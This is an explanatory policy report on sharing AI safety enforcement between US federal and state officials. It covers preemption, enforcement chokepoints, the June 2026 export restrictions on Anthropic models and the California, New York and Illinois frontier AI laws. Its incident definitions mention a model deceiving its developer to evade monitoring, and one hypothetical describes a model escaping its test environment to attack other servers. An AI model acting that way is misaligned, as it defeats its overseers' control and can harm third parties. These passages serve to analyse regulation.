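# Sharing AI Safety Enforcement Between Federal and State Governments

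## Who enforces AI safety rules in the United States, and when is one office a chokepoint?

Most of the AI safety rules in force in the United States are state laws that place duties on the companies that train the most capable AI models, which the statutes call frontier developers. The term generally covers companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The laws target catastrophic risk, the risk that a model contributes to mass casualties or very large damage, though the exact thresholds differ by law. A developer typically has to publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and limits that risk. It also has to report critical safety incidents to the government by a deadline. These incidents include unauthorized access to a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behavior.

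Three states have passed laws of this kind: California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute, and the federal arrangements that exist as of December 2026 are voluntary. On September 29, 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a safety accord with President Trump. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the accord as a self-regulatory framework. In December, each company agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

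### Who holds which powers

Congress can write rules for the whole country, and federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, but Congress has mostly not used that power on AI. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. The November midterms then gave Democrats both chambers, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes incoming committee chairs promising to investigate AI companies, among many other targets. Democrats can open investigations with a simple majority, but passing a law over a president's veto takes two thirds of each chamber, which they lack.

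The president signs or vetoes bills, chooses the heads of federal agencies and directs much of their work through executive orders. An executive order instructs the executive branch but does not bind the states the way a federal statute can. President Trump's order of December 2025 told agencies to challenge state AI laws, but those laws remain enforceable unless a legislature changes them or a court strikes them down, as Schmidt explains in *Trump’s Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws*.

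Federal agencies have only the powers Congress has given them, and with no AI safety statute, they rely on older, more general laws. In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on recent security incidents. The FTC's legal power covers AI safety only indirectly, because the agency has to find a consumer protection violation and cannot charge a company simply for running an unacceptable catastrophic risk.

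The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has the most direct knowledge of frontier models of any federal body but no comparable power. Its official description, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists testing models for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks, helping industry develop voluntary standards, and making voluntary agreements with developers. It lists no power to give companies orders or punish those that refuse. (The name changed after a September 2026 order told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the center's own news items still use CAISI.) NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* records that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon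 Musk's xAI agreed in May 2026 to let CAISI evaluate models before release. Companies can decline to renew such agreements.

Unlike the federal government, states hold the police power, a general authority to regulate for public health, safety and welfare. A state legislature can therefore pass an AI safety law without permission from Congress, unless federal law blocks it.

The state attorney general usually enforces a state's AI safety law. As the state's chief legal officer, the attorney general can investigate companies and controls the state's lawsuits. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, according to the National Association of Attorneys General. The governor appoints one in Alaska, Hawaii, New Hampshire, New Jersey and Wyoming, the legislature chooses in Maine, and the state supreme court chooses in Tennessee. Most state attorneys general therefore do not owe their jobs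 to the governor, and none owe them to the president.

State attorneys general can obtain a great deal when they act together. In August 2026 four states took Meta to trial over alleged harms to children on its platforms. Eight days later, 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia announced a settlement in which Meta admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion, change its products for teenagers and accept an independent auditor (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The case is an imperfect guide to AI safety because plaintiffs had been suing social media companies since 2022 over injuries they said had already happened, whereas a frontier AI law is meant to prevent a catastrophe. Florida has tried something closer to prevention by seeking to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety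 guardrails.

### How federal law displaces state law

All of this state authority is subject to preemption, which means federal law can displace state law. The doctrine rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land." The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) divides preemption into express and implied, and implied preemption into field and conflict preemption.

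In express preemption, the simplest kind, Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate some matter, and courts decide how much the ban covers. In field preemption, the statute has no such wording, but federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that courts infer Congress left no room for state regulation. Nuclear safety and the registration of foreign nationals are two such fields.

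Conflict preemption covers state rules that clash with a particular federal rule, either because a company cannot obey both (impossibility preemption) or because the state rule would obstruct what Congress was trying to do, even if a company could obey both (obstacle preemption). The Supreme Court interprets impossibility broadly. It has found compliance impossible even where the company could have asked the federal government for permission to follow the state rule, or could have stopped selling the product.

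Congress can use a savings clause to shield certain kinds of state law from federal preemption, but Duke University (2022) cautions that the effect depends heavily on the exact wording. Courts may also find implied preemption beyond the terms of an express clause, as the Supreme Court did for lawsuits over automobile safety in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). The Court has also been inconsistent about its "presumption against preemption," the principle that federal law does not override a state's traditional powers unless Congress clearly meant it to. A state that enforces a safety law alongside a new federal statute could therefore spend years in court over whether it still has the right to do so.

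For companies, much depends on whether a federal rule is a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. Suppose Congress required developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. A state could require the same report within 3 days if the federal rule were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling.

| The developer reports on | If the federal rule is a floor | If the federal rule is a ceiling |
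|---|---|---|
| Day 2 | It complies with both rules | It complies with the only rule in force |
| Day 10 | It meets the federal deadline and breaks the state one | It complies; the 3-day deadline has no force |
| Day 20 | It breaks both rules | It breaks the federal rule only |

The choice between a floor and a ceiling matters on day 10. The state can then take the developer to court under a floor, but nobody can under a ceiling, however badly the state's emergency planners wanted the information in the first week. The numbers in this example are invented but realistic. California allows 15 days for such reports, while New York and Illinois chose 72 hours, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

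The same example shows how the forms of preemption differ. An impossibility argument against the 3-day deadline would be weak, because a developer that reports on day 2 complies with both deadlines. An obstacle argument would be stronger if the developer could show that Congress chose 15 days to give engineers time to establish what had happened before they filed. If a federal statute expressly barred states from setting a different deadline, the 3-day deadline would be preempted. If Congress had occupied the whole field of AI incident reporting, even a state rule with the same 15-day deadline would be preempted.

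How uniform the rules should be and how many officials should enforce them are separate choices, although people who argue about preemption often treat them as one. In the day 20 case, the federal ceiling means that only the federal rule applies, but Congress could still let state attorneys general sue to enforce it. This is called concurrent enforcement, meaning that federal and state officials can each act against the same conduct. One draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would suspend state laws on model development for three years but allow both federal and state attorneys general to seek injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something. Congress could also do the reverse, leaving stricter state rules in force but letting only one agency enforce the federal rule.

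### The four tasks of enforcement

A chokepoint is an office whose refusal, delay or misuse of power is enough to decide whether anyone enforces a rule. One test is to suppose that the office does nothing and check whether anyone else could do its job. The answer can differ for each of four tasks: writing the rule, finding the facts, deciding to act and imposing the remedy.

*Writing the rule* belongs first to legislatures, and a Senate minority or a presidential veto can block a federal rule. Agencies often fill in the details afterwards, which creates a less visible chokepoint. The Great American AI Act would let the Secretary of Commerce define when a change to a model is "substantial" enough to trigger new duties. A Secretary who set that bar very high could exempt most updates, and prosecutors could not enforce the duties for those updates.

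*Finding the facts* is unusually hard in this field because the companies hold the evidence. An enforcer needs incident reports, test results, an auditor's access or a subpoena. Under the draft bill, developers would report critical safety incidents to CAISI. If CAISI did not share a report and no law required it to, a state attorney general with full power to sue might never learn that there was a case. Control over the testing body matters for the same reason. CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, and an announcement by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in June 2025 was enough to rename it and, as Carvao (2025) put it, to change the emphasis "from safety to secure innovation." Under the White House accord, the companies hire their own auditors, so much will depend on what those auditors may see and whether anyone outside the company may read their conclusions.

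*Deciding to act* means choosing to open an investigation or file a suit, and the official who makes that choice usually has wide discretion. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is also a vice chair of the president's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. This is awkward because Ferguson attended the December meeting at which the task force agreed the accord's dates with OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which the FTC is investigating. The double role has not prevented the investigation, since the FTC sent the subpoenas in the same month that the president created the task force. But one person has a part in both the cooperative and the coercive side of federal policy, which makes a state attorney general who can bring a case independently more important.

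*Imposing the remedy* usually requires a judge or the company's consent. An enforcer may win a case and obtain very little because the statute caps the fine or officials settle cheaply. A remedy can also help with later fact-finding. For example, Meta's settlement with the states includes an auditor who will check whether the company follows the settlement's terms.

Adding offices to handle one enforcement task does little if another task still depends on a single office. Fifty state attorneys general with the power to sue over a concealed incident cannot do much if one federal center holds every report and declines to share them. Likewise, a public finding will not lead to a penalty if only one official may bring the case and that official is not interested.

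### Two ways a single office can fail

An office that holds one of these tasks alone can fail by not acting when it should. It may have too few staff or too little technical knowledge. It may also have political reasons, such as when the company is an ally or the administration has staked its economic policy on the industry. Outsiders will find it difficult to tell which reason applies, because a case that nobody brings leaves little evidence. Courts offer limited help, since the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that judges should generally presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce.

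The office can also act for improper reasons. An official might investigate a company because its chief executive criticized the president, threaten one developer to help a competitor, or use a safety rule to extract an unrelated concession. The company can at least challenge the subpoena, order or lawsuit before a judge, who can demand reasons. Winning may still take months, and the investigation itself may cause most of the harm to a company about to release a model or sell shares.

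These failures call for different protections, and power can be spread between two offices in two ways. If either office may act alone, one official's refusal no longer decides the matter. A state attorney general can pursue a developer that hid an incident even if a federal agency declines to. But an attorney general who is running for governor can also sue a developer that did nothing wrong, even if the federal agency thinks the suit is unjustified. If both offices must agree, opportunistic suits become harder to bring, but so do justified ones, because each office is now a chokepoint that can block any suit.

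Under concurrent enforcement, either office may act without the other. This mainly protects against inaction, so preventing abuse requires other safeguards. Courts provide some protection, as do clear statutory duties, because an official has less room to invent a violation of a 15-day deadline than of a general duty to be safe. The number of offices alone doesn't determine how much protection they add, since two officials with the same party, donors and single source of evidence may well decline the same case.

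## What has happened when federal officials decided alone?

In June 2026, the executive branch made four decisions about frontier models without needing the agreement of Congress, a court or a state. These decisions are the best evidence so far of how one branch uses its discretion over frontier AI, but they all come from one administration, and the last three involve only two companies.

| Decision | Who acted | Legal authority | Reasons made public | Route of appeal |
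|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2: order on early government access to new models | President Trump | General presidential powers; no AI statute | Cyber defense and US leadership in AI | Companies can decline to take part |
| June 12: license requirement for two Anthropic models | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick | Export control law | National security, without details | Reconsideration within the same bureau for some actions; very limited court review |
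| June 26 and 30: removal of that requirement | Lutnick's department | Export control law | Adequate safeguards and progress in talks with Anthropic | No clear route for anyone who still thought the models unsafe |
| June 26: limited first release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Officials whom OpenAI did not name | None cited | OpenAI cited the government's request | No order to appeal |

### A voluntary order with a classified threshold

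Executive Order 14409 created a way for the government to examine powerful models before their release. It followed Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the order's aims as stronger cybersecurity, protection for critical infrastructure and continued US leadership in AI.

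The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), leaves the main decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence. The director uses classified tests of cyber abilities to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model." The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners," whom the developer and officials choose together. One clause rules out using the order to create a mandatory license. Another prevents anyone from enforcing it against the government, so a developer that shares a model and dislikes what officials do next cannot rely on the order in court.

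According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), early access could help agencies find security vulnerabilities sooner, but coverage would have gaps if a major developer declined to take part.

The order is vaguer about what happens after the 30 days. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the period ends with release to trusted partners, a term the order never defines, and that the order sets no deadline for public release. The order would therefore allow the government and a developer to keep a model within a small group indefinitely, though nothing that extreme has happened in the cases known so far.

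### Why Anthropic switched off two models

On June 12, shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring an export license before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

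Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company now needs a license for something it could previously export freely. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that usually comes before a new regulation. Commerce had often sent such letters to chip companies, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that those letters concerned particular customers, mostly in China. The Anthropic letter covered every foreign national in the world.

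The law probably does not reach that far. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule on military intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Under the regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export, but only if the technology is "released" to that person. Someone who types a question into Fable receives an answer but does not see the model's weights or code.

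Commerce could reply that a model's answers are enough, because a foreign laboratory can ask the model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the responses, a technique called distillation. The Harvard essay counters that people can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the regulations do not treat sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein considers the government's authority plausible on its face, partly because some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves count as controlled technology. But he notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover it.

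The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the White House's former lead official on AI, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could help someone operate a cyber weapon. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted only after the company refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that officials had given the company only verbal evidence. It described the technique as asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and said this turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

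If Anthropic was right, withdrawing Fable did little for security, because attackers could have used GPT-5.5. Outsiders cannot easily check this because the letter gave no details. Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, later told a House committee that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said that CAISI, Commerce's testing center, was responsible for assessing models. In S&P Global's (2026) account of the hearing, he did not explain what CAISI had found.

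Kessler also confirmed that no other department had reviewed the decision. Export license applications normally also go to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but an "is informed" letter does not require their approval. Commerce therefore controlled the fact-finding, the decision to act and the remedy.

Anthropic had few ways to contest the decision. The U.S. Code exempts export control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that normally requires agencies to consult the public on new rules and lets judges strike down arbitrary decisions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Appeals and Judicial Review* allows appeals against some of the bureau's actions, but those appeals go to the Under Secretary. A company can still argue in court that officials violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded their powers, but these claims are harder to win.

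One of Anthropic's customers, the legal technology company Legion LegalTech, sued anyway, asking a federal court in Washington on June 23 to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). The suit ended after Anthropic's models became available again, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The court did not rule on whether using a model counts as an export, so Commerce can still make the same argument about the next model.

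### How the models came back, and what OpenAI did

Commerce reversed itself in two steps. In a letter of June 26, Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 without a license, citing "significant progress" in talks with Anthropic and appropriate safeguards against the model reaching the wrong users (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30 (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026), and access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, 2026).

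Lutnick also wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, but did not elaborate. Readers can't tell from the letter whether these commitments dealt directly with the security problem or gave the government influence over unrelated matters.

On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had asked for this, and chief executive Sam Altman called it "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) adds that OpenAI did not want this kind of access process to become "the long-term default." On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

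Because OpenAI agreed to a request, officials did not have to name a legal power or defend using it, and OpenAI had no order to challenge. Its customers lost almost two weeks of access to a commercial product without learning what risk the government wanted to examine.

### Is this a licensing system?

Several critics say the government has in effect created a licensing system. Adam Conner makes this argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the liberal Center for American Progress. He argues that the June 12 letter showed every developer what could happen to a company that refused a request, so OpenAI's later agreement was voluntary "in name only." Critics elsewhere on the political spectrum agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the June order as a system of preapproval in practice.

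Kessler's testimony supports this interpretation. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they did not follow the June order's process. A company that hears this from the official in charge of export controls has good reason to treat a request as an instruction.

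The comparison with licensing is imperfect, however. An ordinary licensing agency publishes its criteria, accepts applications, gives reasons for refusals and lets applicants appeal. AI developers can be refused without most of those protections. The public evidence also covers only two companies, so it does not show that every frontier developer now waits for approval before a release. Even a company that cooperates gets little certainty. Anthropic said the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but Commerce still restricted the model days later. New evidence of a weakness could justify such a reversal, but developers would want to know what kind of evidence is enough.

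The administration has made it hard to find out what happened when federal officials decided alone. It reportedly finished the voluntary framework under the June order in early August but did not publish it. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* reports that only the participating companies would learn the details, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia. The framework was still secret in October, when Conner returned to the subject in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published by the legal outlet Lawfare. The unanswered questions included which models it covers, who may read it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

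Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a published test of hacking ability could help a developer train a model to pass it, or show an attacker what to look for. But the government could publish the rest. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified while publishing a threshold based on computing power or capability, so that developers at least know whether the review applies to them. Publication would also help other enforcers, such as state attorneys general, who must be able to read the framework to check whether a developer followed it.

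### Security reasons and possible motives

The administration had serious reasons to want the power to act quickly and discreetly. If a jailbreak (a method of getting around a model's safeguards) gives attackers a useful weapon, a months-long public consultation would take too long, and a detailed explanation could teach others the technique. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in statute. The Center for American Progress, which is otherwise very critical, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

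Other facts have made people suspect retaliation. Anthropic and the administration had been in conflict since at least February, when the Defense Department labeled the company a "supply chain risk." The digital rights group EFF says the label followed Anthropic's refusal to let the government use its models for autonomous killing and for spying on Americans. EFF also says a court temporarily blocked the resulting sanctions. When the export letter arrived, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated. Rozenshtein also cites reports that officials had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities.

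Two weeks later, however, officials held back GPT-5.6, a leading product from OpenAI, a company with better relations with the administration, so they do not seem to have been worried only about Anthropic. The quick removal of the controls also fits a security problem that the two sides managed to fix, but it fits a company making concessions under pressure just as well. The public record doesn't settle the officials' motive, and the official assessment that might help has not been released.

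The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns about the models with the White House before the letter. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so Amazon may have had good technical information, but it also has commercial interests. Kessler would not confirm or deny the report, and told the House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call."

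The bureau acted quickly against Anthropic but has been slow elsewhere. S&P cites a finding by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that the bureau had added nobody to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. At the hearing, members of both parties questioned the bureau's priorities. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that more regulation would not necessarily bring more national security.

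Giving states the power to enforce AI safety rules would not have prevented the June 12 letter, because a state cannot veto a federal export decision. Court review and a duty to publish reasons would have offered more protection. State enforcement would matter more if Commerce lifted a restriction too early or never imposed one, and another official had both the evidence and the legal power to act. The emergency powers proposed in the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would at least give federal intervention a clearer basis in statute.

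### Who could enforce the White House accord?

The September 29 accord is less demanding of companies than the June 12 letter was, and no official clearly has the power to enforce it. No statute backs the accord, so no agency can fine a company just for missing the December deadline for safety teams and auditors or the January deadline for internal controls.

The White House could still pressure a company that failed to comply by criticizing it publicly, excluding it from government contracts or withholding early cooperation on its next model. Commerce could also threaten another export letter, but it would struggle to explain why the lack of an auditor makes a model dangerous in foreign hands. The president and his appointees would take these steps only if they wanted to, and they could ignore a breach by an ally while punishing the same breach by a critic.

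Consumer protection law offers a narrower route. The FTC can sue companies for deceiving the public, and every state has a similar law that its attorney general can enforce. If a developer told customers that an independent auditor was checking its safeguards when it had hired nobody, the FTC or a state attorney general could sue. If the developer instead admitted in January that it had missed the deadline, a deception case would be much weaker, although an enforcer might argue that the original promise had misled customers.

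Such a case would be awkward for the FTC's chairman because he sits on the president's AI task force. A state attorney general would not have that conflict, but might never see what the auditor found.

### What an "independent" federal regulator can still be

One response to these problems is to put an independent federal commission in charge of AI safety. Congress used this design for the FTC in 1914. Its five commissioners serve staggered seven-year terms, and the statute allowed the president to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." The Supreme Court upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935).

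President Trump tested the limit on removing FTC commissioners in March 2025 by removing two of them, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. Slaughter sued. On June 29, 2026, the day before Commerce lifted its controls on Anthropic's models, the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3. The justices overruled *Humphrey's Executor* and held that the limit violates the Constitution, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power and "must therefore be controlled by the Chief Executive," as quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026).

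Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the ruling lets the president dismiss the heads of many "independent agencies" besides the FTC at will. The Federal Reserve may be an exception. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that in a separate, narrow decision the same day, the Court sided with a Federal Reserve official because the administration had not let her argue her case before firing her. An AI regulator that investigated companies and brought cases would resemble the FTC much more than a central bank.

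Congress could still give an AI commission expert members, fixed terms and its own staff. But if the commission opened a case against a developer close to the White House, the president could dismiss the commissioners who voted for it. The threat of dismissal alone might lead commissioners to avoid such cases.

Supporters of presidential control see this as an advantage because voters can hold a president responsible for bad decisions about AI but cannot remove a commissioner who makes them. That argument is stronger when the public can see what the president's officials decided and why, which was not true of the June 12 letter or the testing framework. Even after *Slaughter*, Congress can require a federal AI regulator to publish its findings and reasons. It can also give companies a proper appeal to the courts and let officials whom the president cannot dismiss bring their own cases.

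## What can states require of AI developers today, and who enforces it?

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the only one of the three state frontier AI laws in force. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027. Until then, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is the only official in the country who can ask a court for a penalty written specifically for frontier developers.

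According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), SB 53 replaced SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom then convened an expert group to work out a different approach. New York and Illinois later borrowed heavily from California, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three laws as using the same core template. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed this kind of copying as "reverse federalism," a way to reach a national standard through the states.

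The laws still differ in ways that matter for enforcement.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
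| Mandatory independent audit | No | No | Yes, every year |
| Who sues for the main penalties | Attorney general only | Attorney general | Attorney general only |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### What companies have to do

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) creates two tiers of company. The first is all frontier developers, whose models are trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The second is "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

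Every frontier developer has to publish a short report with each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers have to write a safety framework and publish summaries of their risk assessments. They also have to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, including models the public may never see.

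SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large developers. If a company with $100 million in revenue trains a model above the threshold and conceals a serious incident, it has broken the law but does not owe the penalty. Illinois's main penalty clause has the same gap.

The safety framework has to cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights and how it responds to incidents. The company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and neither California nor Illinois lets officials reject a framework for being too weak. Both states legally require the company to follow the framework it publishes, but the company can change it as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

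### Which incidents count

California and Illinois define catastrophic risk in the same way: a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. They also share a definition of a critical safety incident, which has four parts:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
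- harm from a catastrophic risk that has actually materialized
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

This reporting requirement is narrower than it first appears. If a foreign government stole the weights of a leading model, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first part until someone was hurt. If a model broke out of its test environment and attacked another company's servers, the third part would not apply unless the attack injured someone. The fourth part might apply, but the developer would first have to judge whether the model had been deceptive and how much the episode raised the risk of a catastrophe.

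This is why it is uncertain whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) says it is unclear whether any incident of the past year met California's threshold, and that much of what the public knows came from companies that chose to disclose it. Illinois's shorter 72-hour deadline would not help, because it applies only once an event meets the definition.

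State officials cannot easily fix the definition themselves. Cal OES has no general power to write rules under SB 53. The Department of Technology must recommend updates each year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only to the definitions of frontier models and developers, and the legislature would have to adopt them. The Illinois emergency agency designs reporting forms and sets fees, but the statute does not authorize it to add new kinds of reportable incident. After the July intrusion, Newsom therefore had to ask experts to recommend changes to the law. The proposals include adding loss-of-control incidents like that one (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight*, 2026).

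### Who checks a company's claims?

Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars auditors with a financial interest in the developer and forbids the developer from tying auditors' pay to the result. The developer must give auditors unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the law, but it can make them read sensitive documents on its premises and restrict note-taking.

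The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's framework and disclosure rules, so a developer that carefully follows a weak framework could pass. The developer also picks the auditor and can hire a different one the next year, which puts some pressure on the auditor to be agreeable even without a bonus for a clean result.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the attorney general. Either office can ask for access to the report, but the company can still redact trade secrets and security details. If the attorney general suspected that the redactions hid a violation, the office would probably have to open an investigation to see the redacted material.

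California does not yet require frontier AI developers to hire auditors, but two new laws should make qualified auditors easier to find. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organizations, private bodies that can assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors (StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026)).

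California and Illinois also protect employees who report dangers, which gives officials another source of evidence. These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed a problem would have to rely on older whistleblower laws. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that companies had pressed the bill's author about the harm insiders could do by revealing proprietary information.

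### A state can have its own chokepoint

SB 53's penalties require a civil action "brought only by the Attorney General" (California Business and Professions Code, section 22757.15). Cal OES can read incident reports but cannot sue over them, and neither county district attorneys nor members of the public can seek these penalties. However, a covered employee who suffers retaliation for reporting a danger can go to court directly.

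In California, companies send their incident reports to Cal OES, an office in the governor's administration, not to the attorney general. Cal OES is allowed to pass reports on to other state agencies, but SB 53 does not require it to give them to the attorney general. In the worst case, a governor's appointee could keep a damaging report from the only official who can act on it. The attorney general would still have other sources, including employees, the company's publications and the press.

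Illinois avoids this problem by requiring companies to report to the emergency agency and the attorney general at the same time. From January 2027, a large developer must also file a disclosure statement with the agency, naming its main owners and contacts, before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The agency can itself fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file or to correct false information. A full year of fines would total $365,000, a small sum for a company with revenue above $500 million. Only the attorney general can seek the law's penalties for more serious violations, such as hiding an incident or ignoring the company's own framework.

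California and Illinois also concentrate power at the state level by limiting local regulation. California's SB 53 overrides city and county rules adopted in 2025 or later on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state. San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, therefore cannot pass its own rules to fill gaps in California's regulation of catastrophic risk.

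A single prosecutor can develop expertise and apply an ambiguous law consistently, and a company does not have to defend the same conduct against 58 county district attorneys. Relying on one office also becomes less risky in January, when the attorneys general of New York and Illinois can begin to enforce similar duties against many of the same companies. If Bonta's successor declined to act on a concealed incident, another state's attorney general might be able to, provided that state's law also covered the incident.

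### When a state accepts a federal rule instead

SB 53 and SB 315 both contain a clause that lets a developer follow an equivalent federal rule in place of the state one. In California it works as follows:

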